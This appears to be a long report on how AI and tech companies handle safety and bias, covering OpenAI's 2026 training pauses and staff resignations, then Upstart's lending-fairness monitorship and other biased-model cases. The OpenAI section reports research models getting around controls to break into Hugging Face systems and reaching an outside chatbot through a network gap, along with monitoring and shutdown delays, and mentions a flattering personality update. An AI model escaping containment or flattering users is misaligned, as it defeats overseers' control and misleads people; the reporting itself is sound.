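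One reason to review personality updates less strictly than biological weapons risks is that a company can reverse a bad update in a day but can't undo the release of a weapon. Another is that strict reviews are expensive, and a company that constantly updates its product can't prepare a safety case for every change in tone. Neither reason addresses the harm an update can do before the company notices. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly because users complained loudly about its flattery, but a user who enjoys being told he has discovered a new kind of mathematics has no reason to complain.

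Reviews before launch may also come too early to catch everyday harms. After a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users who are attempting cyberattacks, developing biological weapons or copying its models, and for signs that a model itself is misbehaving. A similar search for everyday harms would track, for example, whether heavy users become more isolated over several months. Someone would also need the authority to withdraw a popular model based on the findings.

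### Two pauses and a canceled launch

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest model intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking.

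On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra around the same time with stronger safeguards. The framework therefore changed the terms of the release, and perhaps its timing, but didn't stop OpenAI from selling the model.

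The second pause began after a model in training found a gap in the network settings on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order, and in September most of the delay came after the problem was detected.

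These pauses show that OpenAI will delay valuable work after a serious security failure. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to misbehavior that makes money. A model that breaks into another company's computers endangers OpenAI's own systems and reputation, and the break-in brings in no revenue, so no one has to argue against a successful product to stop it.

The pauses may also have hurt OpenAI less than they seemed to. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Such a company loses less by pausing a training run if it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. Altman was also discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, which would have kept OpenAI from losing ground to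 them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October 2026 because it had failed the company's own safety tests. This is stronger evidence than a training pause because canceling a launch gives up revenue more directly. OpenAI also had a failed test this time, which is much harder for a product team to dismiss than the testers' doubts it had to weigh against good results in April 2025.

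### Staff who don't trust the process

Days after the canceled launch, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He argued that AI is now too capable for developers to release systems and fix problems as they emerge. He said they should learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

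OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The pauses and the canceled launch support that reply. They don't fully answer Robinson's criticism of a culture of finding problems late, because OpenAI paused in August and September only after models had gotten past its controls.

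Robinson knew the process better than almost any outsider, and he resigned before criticizing it. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that some readers were less impressed and wanted people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. That would help readers judge what a resignation cost someone, but not whether the criticism is correct.

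Other departures are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time and said an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, responded that OpenAI should disclose what kind of information was involved, given how much damage such a step could do. Dismissing the researchers for sharing safety concerns could discourage others from raising theirs, whereas dismissing them for leaking technical secrets would reveal little about how OpenAI treats dissent.

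The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many current employees at both companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

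Those sources were anonymous, and they feared a decision that executives haven't yet made. The companies were still holding the models back, as a working release process should when nobody can control a model. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security.

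Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company could still earn money from such a model by using it to develop products in science, math or business software. Control over public releases wouldn't be enough to stop this, because the company wouldn't have to release the model. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

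<!-- Note for the editor: No source pages were supplied for the Grok and Character.AI decisions, OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the Delaware and California attorneys general, or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Apart from what earlier sections already report, those passages rest on general knowledge. Their dates, the $8 subscription price, the share of minors among Character.AI's users and the terms of the commitments should be checked against primary documents before publication. -->

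## Accuracy against fairness in Upstart's lending model

Upstart is a US company whose machine learning model assesses applicants for consumer loans and sets their interest rates. From December 2020 to March 2024 it let an outside monitor test the model for discrimination. The monitor found that a slightly less accurate version would probably have met the company's needs while reducing a disparity that affected Black applicants. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's advice on testing but rejected the part that could have required it to use such a version.

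### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to reach people with short credit histories. It used data that most lenders ignored, including where applicants had studied. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this, and Democratic senators wrote to the company with their own concerns.

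On December 1, 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. No court or regulator had ordered the appointment. Upstart paid for the work voluntarily, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* Relman Colfax described the monitor's job as to "evaluate and make recommendations", so Upstart could reject what it recommended.

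Upstart changed how it used education data before any testing began, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report. It began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges.

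### The disparate impact test

US lending law bans two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. A lender can do this without putting race in its model if it uses a close proxy, a variable that improves the model's predictions mainly because it is correlated with race.

The monitor found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables did predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they were useful. Because the monitor tested variables one at a time, it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless variables into a proxy.

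Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule or model that is neutral on its face. It requires no intent to discriminate. The test has three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Does a less discriminatory alternative exist, meaning another model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity?

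In a lawsuit, the plaintiff must prove the first and third points, and the lender must prove the second. Federal agencies supported this rule during the monitorship but have retreated from enforcing it since 2025.

For the first step, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio:

Adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate ÷ comparison group's approval rate

If a lender approves 34 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.85. Under a traditional rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The monitor chose a stricter threshold of 0.90, so a ratio of 0.85 would trigger a search for alternatives. To reach 0.90, the lender would have to approve 36 percent of Black applicants, or 200 more per 10,000 Black applicants.

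The monitor also checked whether a disparity was too large to be likely by chance. The six-point gap in the example is smaller than typical chance variation when each group has 100 applicants, but almost nine times that variation when each has 10,000.

Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and early 2022, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor's third report. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates in the 2022 data, but their ratios were above 0.90. The monitor noted that such disparities are common in credit models and do not by themselves prove a violation.

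### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of Black to white approval rates depends on who applies. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker that no rule requires a lender's applicants to resemble the country's population. Suppose one lender advertises only to people with excellent credit and approves 90 percent of its 1,000 Black applicants and 95 percent of its white applicants. Its ratio is about 0.95. A second lender advertises to everyone and approves 34 percent of its 10,000 Black applicants and 40 percent of its white applicants. Its ratio is lower, at 0.85, but it approves 3,400 Black applicants, compared with 900 at the first lender. The monitor's final report makes a similar point, warning lenders not to be reassured by a good ratio if their marketing has already screened people out.

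A lender could also improve its approval ratio by approving some Black applicants at random. That would give some people loans they can't repay and still turn away others who could repay. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that regulators should therefore also ask whether a model identifies creditworthy people equally well in every group. This goal can conflict with improving the ratio, because better data on a group may lead a model to approve fewer of its members.

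The monitor partly accounted for this problem. It would not recommend an alternative that predicted risk much less accurately for another protected group. But it did not complete that check on the model it favored, because Upstart had replaced the original model by then.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor assumed that Upstart's model passed the second step because a lender has a legitimate need to predict who will default and who will repay early. When borrowers repay early, investors lose interest they expected to earn.

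To find alternatives, the monitor's team retrained the core of Upstart's model many times with different combinations of its existing variables and different training settings. They measured each version's accuracy and the disparities between groups. Most versions were too inaccurate or didn't improve the ratios enough, so the team ruled them out. The third report discusses two of the rest, Model 2 and Model 4.

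| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both versions improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 improved them more and brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90 in the test, but the monitor judged its loss of accuracy too large. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

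Upstart adopted the 0.90 line for deciding when to search for alternatives. It also developed a newer method based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Upstart planned to use this method only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing its operating costs. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would search with a more traditional method.

Upstart made an exception for models that overestimated a protected group's risk of default compared with other applicants. It would use the newer method to correct that error whenever the ratio was below 0.90. At a ratio of 0.85, Upstart would therefore always search, but the method would depend on whether the model made that error. The monitor recommended using the newer method for every ratio below 0.90, if it worked as well as Upstart believed.

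### Two tests of the same loss of accuracy

Searching for a fairer model has no effect unless the lender is willing to adopt one. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much less accurate an alternative model could be and still count as serving the same business need.

Both started from cross-validation, a standard way to test a model on borrowers it has not seen. Upstart divides its past borrowers into equal groups, trains the model on all but one, and measures its error on the group left out. It repeats this until it has left out each group once, and then averages the errors. In this invented example, a lower error is better:

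| Group left out | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 483 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 520 | 523 | 3 |
| Average | 500 | 504 | 4 |

The monitor asked how far the current model's average might move if Upstart tested it on another set of similar borrowers. The errors in the example have a standard deviation of 15.8. Dividing by the square root of the number of groups, five, gives a standard error of 7.1. The average would fall between about 493 and 507 roughly 68 percent of the time. The alternative passes because its average, 504, is inside that range.

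Upstart compared the two models group by group. In the example, the alternative is worse in every group, by an average of 4 points with a standard error of 0.45. A gap almost nine times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the alternative fails.

The tests give different results because some groups of borrowers are harder to predict than others, whichever model the lender uses. That variation widens the monitor's range but cancels out when Upstart subtracts one model's error from the other's.

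Upstart has the better method for finding out which model is more accurate on borrowers like those in the data. The monitor argued that by deploying a model, Upstart implicitly accepts any performance within that model's likely range. But accepting unavoidable variation doesn't mean accepting a worse average. A commuter whose train takes between 25 and 35 minutes, and 30 on average, would still prefer it to one that averages 34.

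The monitor's range also narrows as a lender runs more comparisons. With five groups, the monitor calculated a range of 10 points either side of the average for Upstart's model. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart normally runs, the range was about 5 points either side, and Model 2's extra 4.8 points fell just inside it. The monitor thought the narrower range was probably too small because the comparisons were not independent. Even so, running more comparisons can rule out an alternative model when its cost to the business has not changed.

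Upstart's test has a different weakness. It doesn't measure whether a difference in accuracy is large enough to matter. With enough data, even a loss of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant. Developers train the current model to minimize the error that the test measures, so a version chosen partly for fairness will usually score worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely adopt a fairer model, and the monitor warned that such a lender's testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

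Upstart typically updates its model only if the new version reduces the error by at least one point, because an update has costs. This practice suggests that Upstart could tolerate losing up to a point of accuracy for the sake of fairness, but it doesn't justify a loss of 4.8 points.

The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy in development lasts when a model is used on new borrowers. It trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce disparities. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better in two of five subsets.

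This result supports the monitor's view that small differences found during development may not matter once a model is in use, but it is only one experiment. The models were simpler than Upstart's. The team had also used data from as late as 2021 to decide which variables to drop, so the fairer model may have benefited from information about the later period.

A better test might combine the two approaches by measuring the difference directly, as Upstart does, and comparing it with a tolerance set in advance. In the invented example, the true difference is probably between 3 and 5 points. A lender that can show losses below 6 points don't materially affect its business should adopt the alternative, while one that can tolerate only 2 should not. Some lenders already use a similar test. If they accept a 5 percent drop in a model's performance on later borrowers before rebuilding it, they accept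 the same drop for a fairer model.

The law does not settle how large the tolerance should be. Under the official commentary on the main lending rule, the test is whether the business need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, and one of them read that as comparable rather than identical. The monitor thought a court could well accept its approach, but conceded that another court might require the alternative to match the current model's accuracy.

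### Who would bear the cost

Upstart earns most of its money by arranging loans that other firms fund. Fees made up $348 million of its $365 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). Banks and credit unions keep some of the loans, institutional investors buy others, and Upstart holds some itself.

A fairer model would therefore have increased Upstart's direct revenue, because more borrowers would have accepted loans. Removing scam ads, by contrast, cost Meta revenue. Upstart's partners would have borne most of the loss. If they expected $100 million in profit from a pool of loans, Model 2 would have reduced it to $96.4 million, and Model 4 to $87.8 million.

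Upstart argued that it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy and could take their money elsewhere. The monitor agreed that sustained poor performance would probably drive them away. Upstart might have used some of its extra fees to compensate them, but the fee per loan is withheld from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether those fees would have been enough.

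The estimated losses may be too high, because the monitor assumed the current model's predictions were correct and so counted any disagreement with them as an error by the alternative model. In a separate check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, the current model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred. If the current model also overestimates the risk of the additional borrowers, lending to them would be more profitable than the monitor estimated.

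Model 2 was also about as good as the current model at identifying borrowers who would default, so much of its extra error may have come from predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not harm the borrower. However, that comparison did not test how accurately the models estimated each borrower's probability of default, and lenders need accurate probabilities to set interest rates.

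Model 2 would have lowered partners' annual return by an estimated 0.45 percentage points. As a rough comparison, Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average return on eight recent quarters of loans at 7.09 points above that of US Treasury bonds. The loss would be about 6 percent of that margin, which most investors would notice but might accept.

Actual returns also differ from predictions for reasons unrelated to fairness. By mid-2026 Upstart expected most of its personal loans from five quarters in 2023 and 2024 to miss the returns it had targeted when it made them. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, told American Banker that a lender is "probably kidding" itself if it thinks half a percentage point of measured performance decides whether it makes a profit. But investors whose loans have already missed their targets may be less willing to accept a further loss. Hoopes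 said that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default.

### What the monitor changed

Upstart's responses to the main recommendations in Relman Colfax's final report were:

| Recommendation | Upstart's response |
|---|---|
| Test variables for close proxies | Adopted |
| Limit variables that could reveal an applicant's age | Adopted |
| Search for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90 | Adopted |
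| Use the newer search method whenever a ratio is below 0.90 | Adopted only in part |
| Accept a fairer model within the current model's range of uncertainty | Declined |

Upstart agreed to search more thoroughly for disparities and for ways to reduce them, but it kept control of the decision that could have cost its partners money. The monitor could not overrule Upstart and could only put pressure on it by publishing their disagreement. Upstart could respond that the law was unclear and that an expert had conceded this.

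Upstart also benefited from updating its model quickly, whether or not it intended to. The monitor took so long to analyze the model that Upstart had replaced it before the recommendation was ready. An outside reviewer of a frequently updated model would need either faster access or the power to delay updates until the review is complete.

Upstart also proposed helping disadvantaged applicants through a special credit program, which US law allows for groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans on good terms. The program would have lowered interest rates for some applicants based on where they lived, and each lending partner could choose whether to join. Partners would have accepted any cost voluntarily, but lending would have stayed the same at those that didn't join. The monitor and the two advocacy groups took no position on the proposal's merits and declined to collaborate on it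 or endorse it.

The monitor's lack of power may also have made the project possible. Upstart shared data and modeling techniques even though tests of a lending model can produce evidence for a lawsuit. The monitor suspected that many companies would have withheld this information. The public reports gave other lenders a detailed example of how to test a working credit model, and the monitor knew of companies that had used the reports to improve their own programs.

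Hoopes told American Banker that Upstart had found a different change that made its model fairer without making it less accurate. Such improvements are possible because a developer rarely finds the best model on the first attempt. But they don't resolve the dispute over what a lender should do when the fairer model is less accurate.

### Upstart since the monitorship

In December 2025 Upstart released a major update, Model 25. Upstart matched past applicants to similar loans they had taken from other lenders, so the model could learn from people it had rejected or lost to competitors. According to Upstart, the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large for loans it had not previously won. The update addresses a limitation the monitor identified in 2022, when the training data covered only people who had received loans through Upstart. If the model had been underestimating rejected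 applicants' ability to repay, better data on them could make it both fairer and more accurate.

Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* calculates that the updated model approves 52 percent more Black applicants than a traditional model with seven inputs, at interest rates 32 percent lower. That is a substantial benefit if the traditional model is representative of those other lenders use. But these figures don't show that the disparity has gone. If a lender replaces a model that approves 22 percent of Black applicants and 28 percent of white applicants with one that approves 34 and 40 percent, Black approvals rise by 55 percent, but the Black approval rate is still only 85 percent of the white rate. Showing whether Upstart is passing up a fairer model would require comparing its model with an alternative version of it.

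Shareholders have also filed a class action against Upstart in a California federal court over its statements about its AI. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* cites the suit as a sign that investors are scrutinizing what companies say about AI.

Upstart is trying to become a bank. On July 23, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, conditionally approved Upstart's application on the same day it issued its first denial in years (Lucy, 2026, *Inside Upstart's journey to get a bank charter approval*). Upstart still needed approval from two other federal regulators (Bacudo, 2026, *Upstart wins conditional approval for national bank*). Its chief risk officer, Annie Delgado, is due to run the bank.

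According to Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, the new bank would become the "primary originator" of Upstart's loans and displace the partner banks that are now the lenders of record. It would answer directly to a bank supervisor that, unlike the monitor, can issue orders. But Bacudo reports that Upstart expects outside firms to keep buying most of the loans, so Upstart would still depend on investors who want accurate predictions.

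## When companies have fixed biased models and when they have not

Upstart refused to commit to a fairer model that was less accurate, but some biased models cost little to repair. One of them is a health-care model that UnitedHealth Group sold to hospitals. It gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less ill. In tests, changing what the model predicted removed most of the bias.

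### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use models to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such model at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for enrollment and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45 percent.

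The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Spending is convenient to predict because insurers already record it, but it does not always reflect how ill a patient is. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One receives $10,000 of care and the other $8,200, because she has trouble getting to appointments. A model that predicts spending will tend to score her lower although she is just as ill. At the hospital, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

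At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A company that checked the model only against its target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. The model underestimated Black patients' illness because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

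Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
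| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness was clearly worse than the one trained on total costs at finding the most expensive patients. But these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and it did almost as well on avoidable costs. A hospital that switched to it would mostly lose accuracy about spending that the program was unlikely to prevent. Upstart could not change what its model predicted as easily, because a lender needs to know who will repay.

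### What the maker did and said

The researchers contacted the maker after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758, and the model still did not use race. The researchers agreed to keep working with the maker, unpaid, on a better version for a future release.

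The company conceded less in public. On the day the study appeared, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the model, called Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. The company replied that the study had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. It added that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care.

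That reply is right about what the model predicted but unconvincing about how hospitals used it. *Unabashed Bias* (Omar, 2021) points out that the maker's brochure had promised to flag people "before their health becomes catastrophic", and that customers could not easily have found the bias because the maker did not disclose how the model worked.

Doctors at the hospital in the study did not close the gap either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent.

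The 84 percent figure comes from a test on past data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enroll. Obermeyer later said that the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors had all missed the problem (Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*). In 2023 he said that many of the algorithms then in use for this purpose had the same bias (Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*), so one maker's repair evidently did not spread to the whole industry.

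### Changing who sees a housing ad

When landlords advertise on Facebook, they choose an eligible audience, and Meta's models select who in that audience sees the ad, favoring people who are likely to respond. If women click on an apartment ad more often than men, the models may show it mostly to women, although the landlord never asked for that.

In 2019 a team led by researchers at Northeastern University bought ads on Facebook and found that the company delivered some of them to audiences skewed by race and sex, even when the targeting was neutral. The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with discrimination the same year and referred the case to the Justice Department, which settled it in June 2022. Meta paid $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The payment equaled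 roughly half a minute of Meta's 2022 revenue, which was about $117 billion.

The fine is unlikely to have changed Meta's behavior, but the settlement put its ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time, according to Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement*. Meta had to stop using a tool that sent housing ads to people who resembled other users. It also had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, to make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

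Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares them with a sample of the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. It then adjusts how strongly the ad competes in Meta's auctions for further views, to bring the audience closer to the eligible mix, and measures again. Meta estimates race with a method called BISG, which combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighborhood. Meta used a 50 percent probability threshold to assign people to groups, so some assignments are bound to be wrong.

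The settlement needed a number for how far an actual audience was from the eligible one. Meta used the Earth Mover's Distance, which in this setting is the smallest share of views that would have to move between groups to make the two match. Here is an invented ad:

| Group | Eligible audience | Actual audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | −3 |
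| Black | 15% | 10% | −5 |
| Asian | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Eight percent of the views would have to move between groups, so the variance is 8 percent if every move counts the same. This ad would meet a limit of 10 percent but exceed a limit of 5 percent.

Meta had to bring only a set share of ads within each limit, and the required shares rose in stages. In one period, the targets for estimated race and ethnicity were 80.1 percent of ads within the wider limit and 56.8 percent within the narrower one. Meta reported 81.3 and 58.8 percent, and Guidehouse, the outside firm that checked compliance, calculated the same figures. Meta therefore narrowly met both targets, but almost one in five of the ads counted still had a variance above 10 percent.

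Guidehouse based its check on totals that Meta supplied and, because more detailed data were unavailable, supplemented them with an artificial dataset. Its figures did not cover every housing ad, and a balanced audience does not prove that more people found homes. This is still the strongest follow-up of any case here, because Meta had a numerical target and an outside firm recalculated the result.

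Oversight of Meta's housing ads system was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to NARFocus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). Once its obligation expires, a company can weigh such a system like any other cost. The system probably loses Meta and its advertisers some clicks, because each ad view it redirects goes to someone the auction would have ranked lower.

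### Amazon, Twitter and Facebook's hate speech filters

In 2014, Amazon began building a model to rate job applicants. Its engineers trained the model on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realized that the model was rating women lower for technical jobs. It penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made the model neutral to such terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways.

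Amazon abandoned the recruiting tool and disbanded the team by early 2017, Reuters reported in 2018. The decision was easy because the tool earned no revenue and often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying solely on them.

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the model that cropped photos for previews seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than Black ones. The company tested the model and published the results in May 2021, which showed a 4 percent difference in favor of white people over Black people and an 8 percent difference in favor of women over men. By then Twitter had begun showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps. The repair cost little because users didn't need the model. After Elon Musk bought the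 company in 2022, it dismissed most of the ethics team that had published the tests.

According to internal documents that the Washington Post described in November 2021, Facebook's hate speech filters treated insults against every race alike. They caught many mild insults against white people and men but missed much of the abuse that users considered worst, which was mostly aimed at minorities. Facebook's researchers proposed focusing automatic removal on that abuse.

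Senior executives rejected the full plan, partly because they feared that conservatives would call it biased. In late 2020, Facebook adopted a narrower version that gave less priority to insults against white people, men and Americans. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said the full plan would have meant removing fewer attacks on women and multiracial people. If so, it would have harmed some of the people it was meant to protect, but the documents suggest that politics also influenced the decision.

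### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who found the bias | Who decided | Outside pressure | Cost of the fix | Measured afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro | University researchers | The maker | State regulators | Probably low | Bias in past data |
| Meta's housing ads | Researchers and HUD | Meta, under a settlement | Federal lawsuit | Not public | Numerical targets, checked by Guidehouse |
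| Amazon's recruiting tool | Amazon | Executives | None known | Low | Nothing, as the project ended |
| Twitter's cropping | Users | Twitter | Bad publicity | Low | No published test |
| Facebook's filters | Facebook's researchers | Senior executives | No legal threat known | Political backlash | No published test |

Companies made cheap repairs without a court order. Meta made an elaborate repair under a settlement, and Facebook adopted only part of a politically risky plan that no US law required. These five cases can't show whether cost or legal exposure mattered more, because the two varied together.

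The repairs also differed in whether they needed information about race. UnitedHealth's new label and Twitter's uncropped photos did not, so nobody could accuse either company of favoring a group. The two most contested repairs were Meta's system, which needed estimates of users' race, and Facebook's plan, which had to distinguish between the groups that people were insulting.

Any such list is a poor sample because it includes only cases that became public. Suppose that 100 companies have biased models. Staff at 50 of them fix the bias quietly, nobody notices it at 40, and outsiders expose it at 10, of which 7 then fix it. The public record contains only the last 10, so a reader would conclude that 70 percent of biased models get fixed, and only after a scandal. In fact, 57 percent were fixed, most of them without a scandal. If only 5 companies had fixed their models quietly, the public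 record would be the same. Readers can learn from the known cases how companies fix biased models, but not how often they do.

### How ethics staff win or lose the argument

Interviews can reveal some disputes that never become public. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found that companies often adopted principles without changing how they built products. The staff had little formal power and had to rely on personal influence.

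Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles. Companies prioritized product launches, so concerns that would delay a launch were unwelcome. They rewarded what they could measure, and ethical harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that staff needed to persuade anyone. Those who spoke up took a personal risk, which could be greater for people from marginalized groups.

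The health-care case suggests one way to overcome the first two obstacles. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the harm and proposed a fix that served the product's stated purpose, so a product manager could accept it as a better prediction of who needs care. Facebook's researchers also had measurements, but their proposal changed whom the product protected, which the company could not decide from data alone.

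Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people doing similar work in industry for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found that organizations commonly acted only under outside pressure, such as press coverage or regulation, so ethics staff may win more arguments when they can point to a lawsuit. Both studies rely on accounts from people who do this work, and product managers might remember the same disputes as cases where the evidence was weak or the fix made the product worse.

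### Less federal enforcement since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules, as far as the law allows. According to the order, such rules push employers and others to consider race to protect themselves. That concern has some basis, since a company can reduce a disparity by treating people differently because of their race. It doesn't apply to a repair like UnitedHealth's, which made the model predict illness better without using race.

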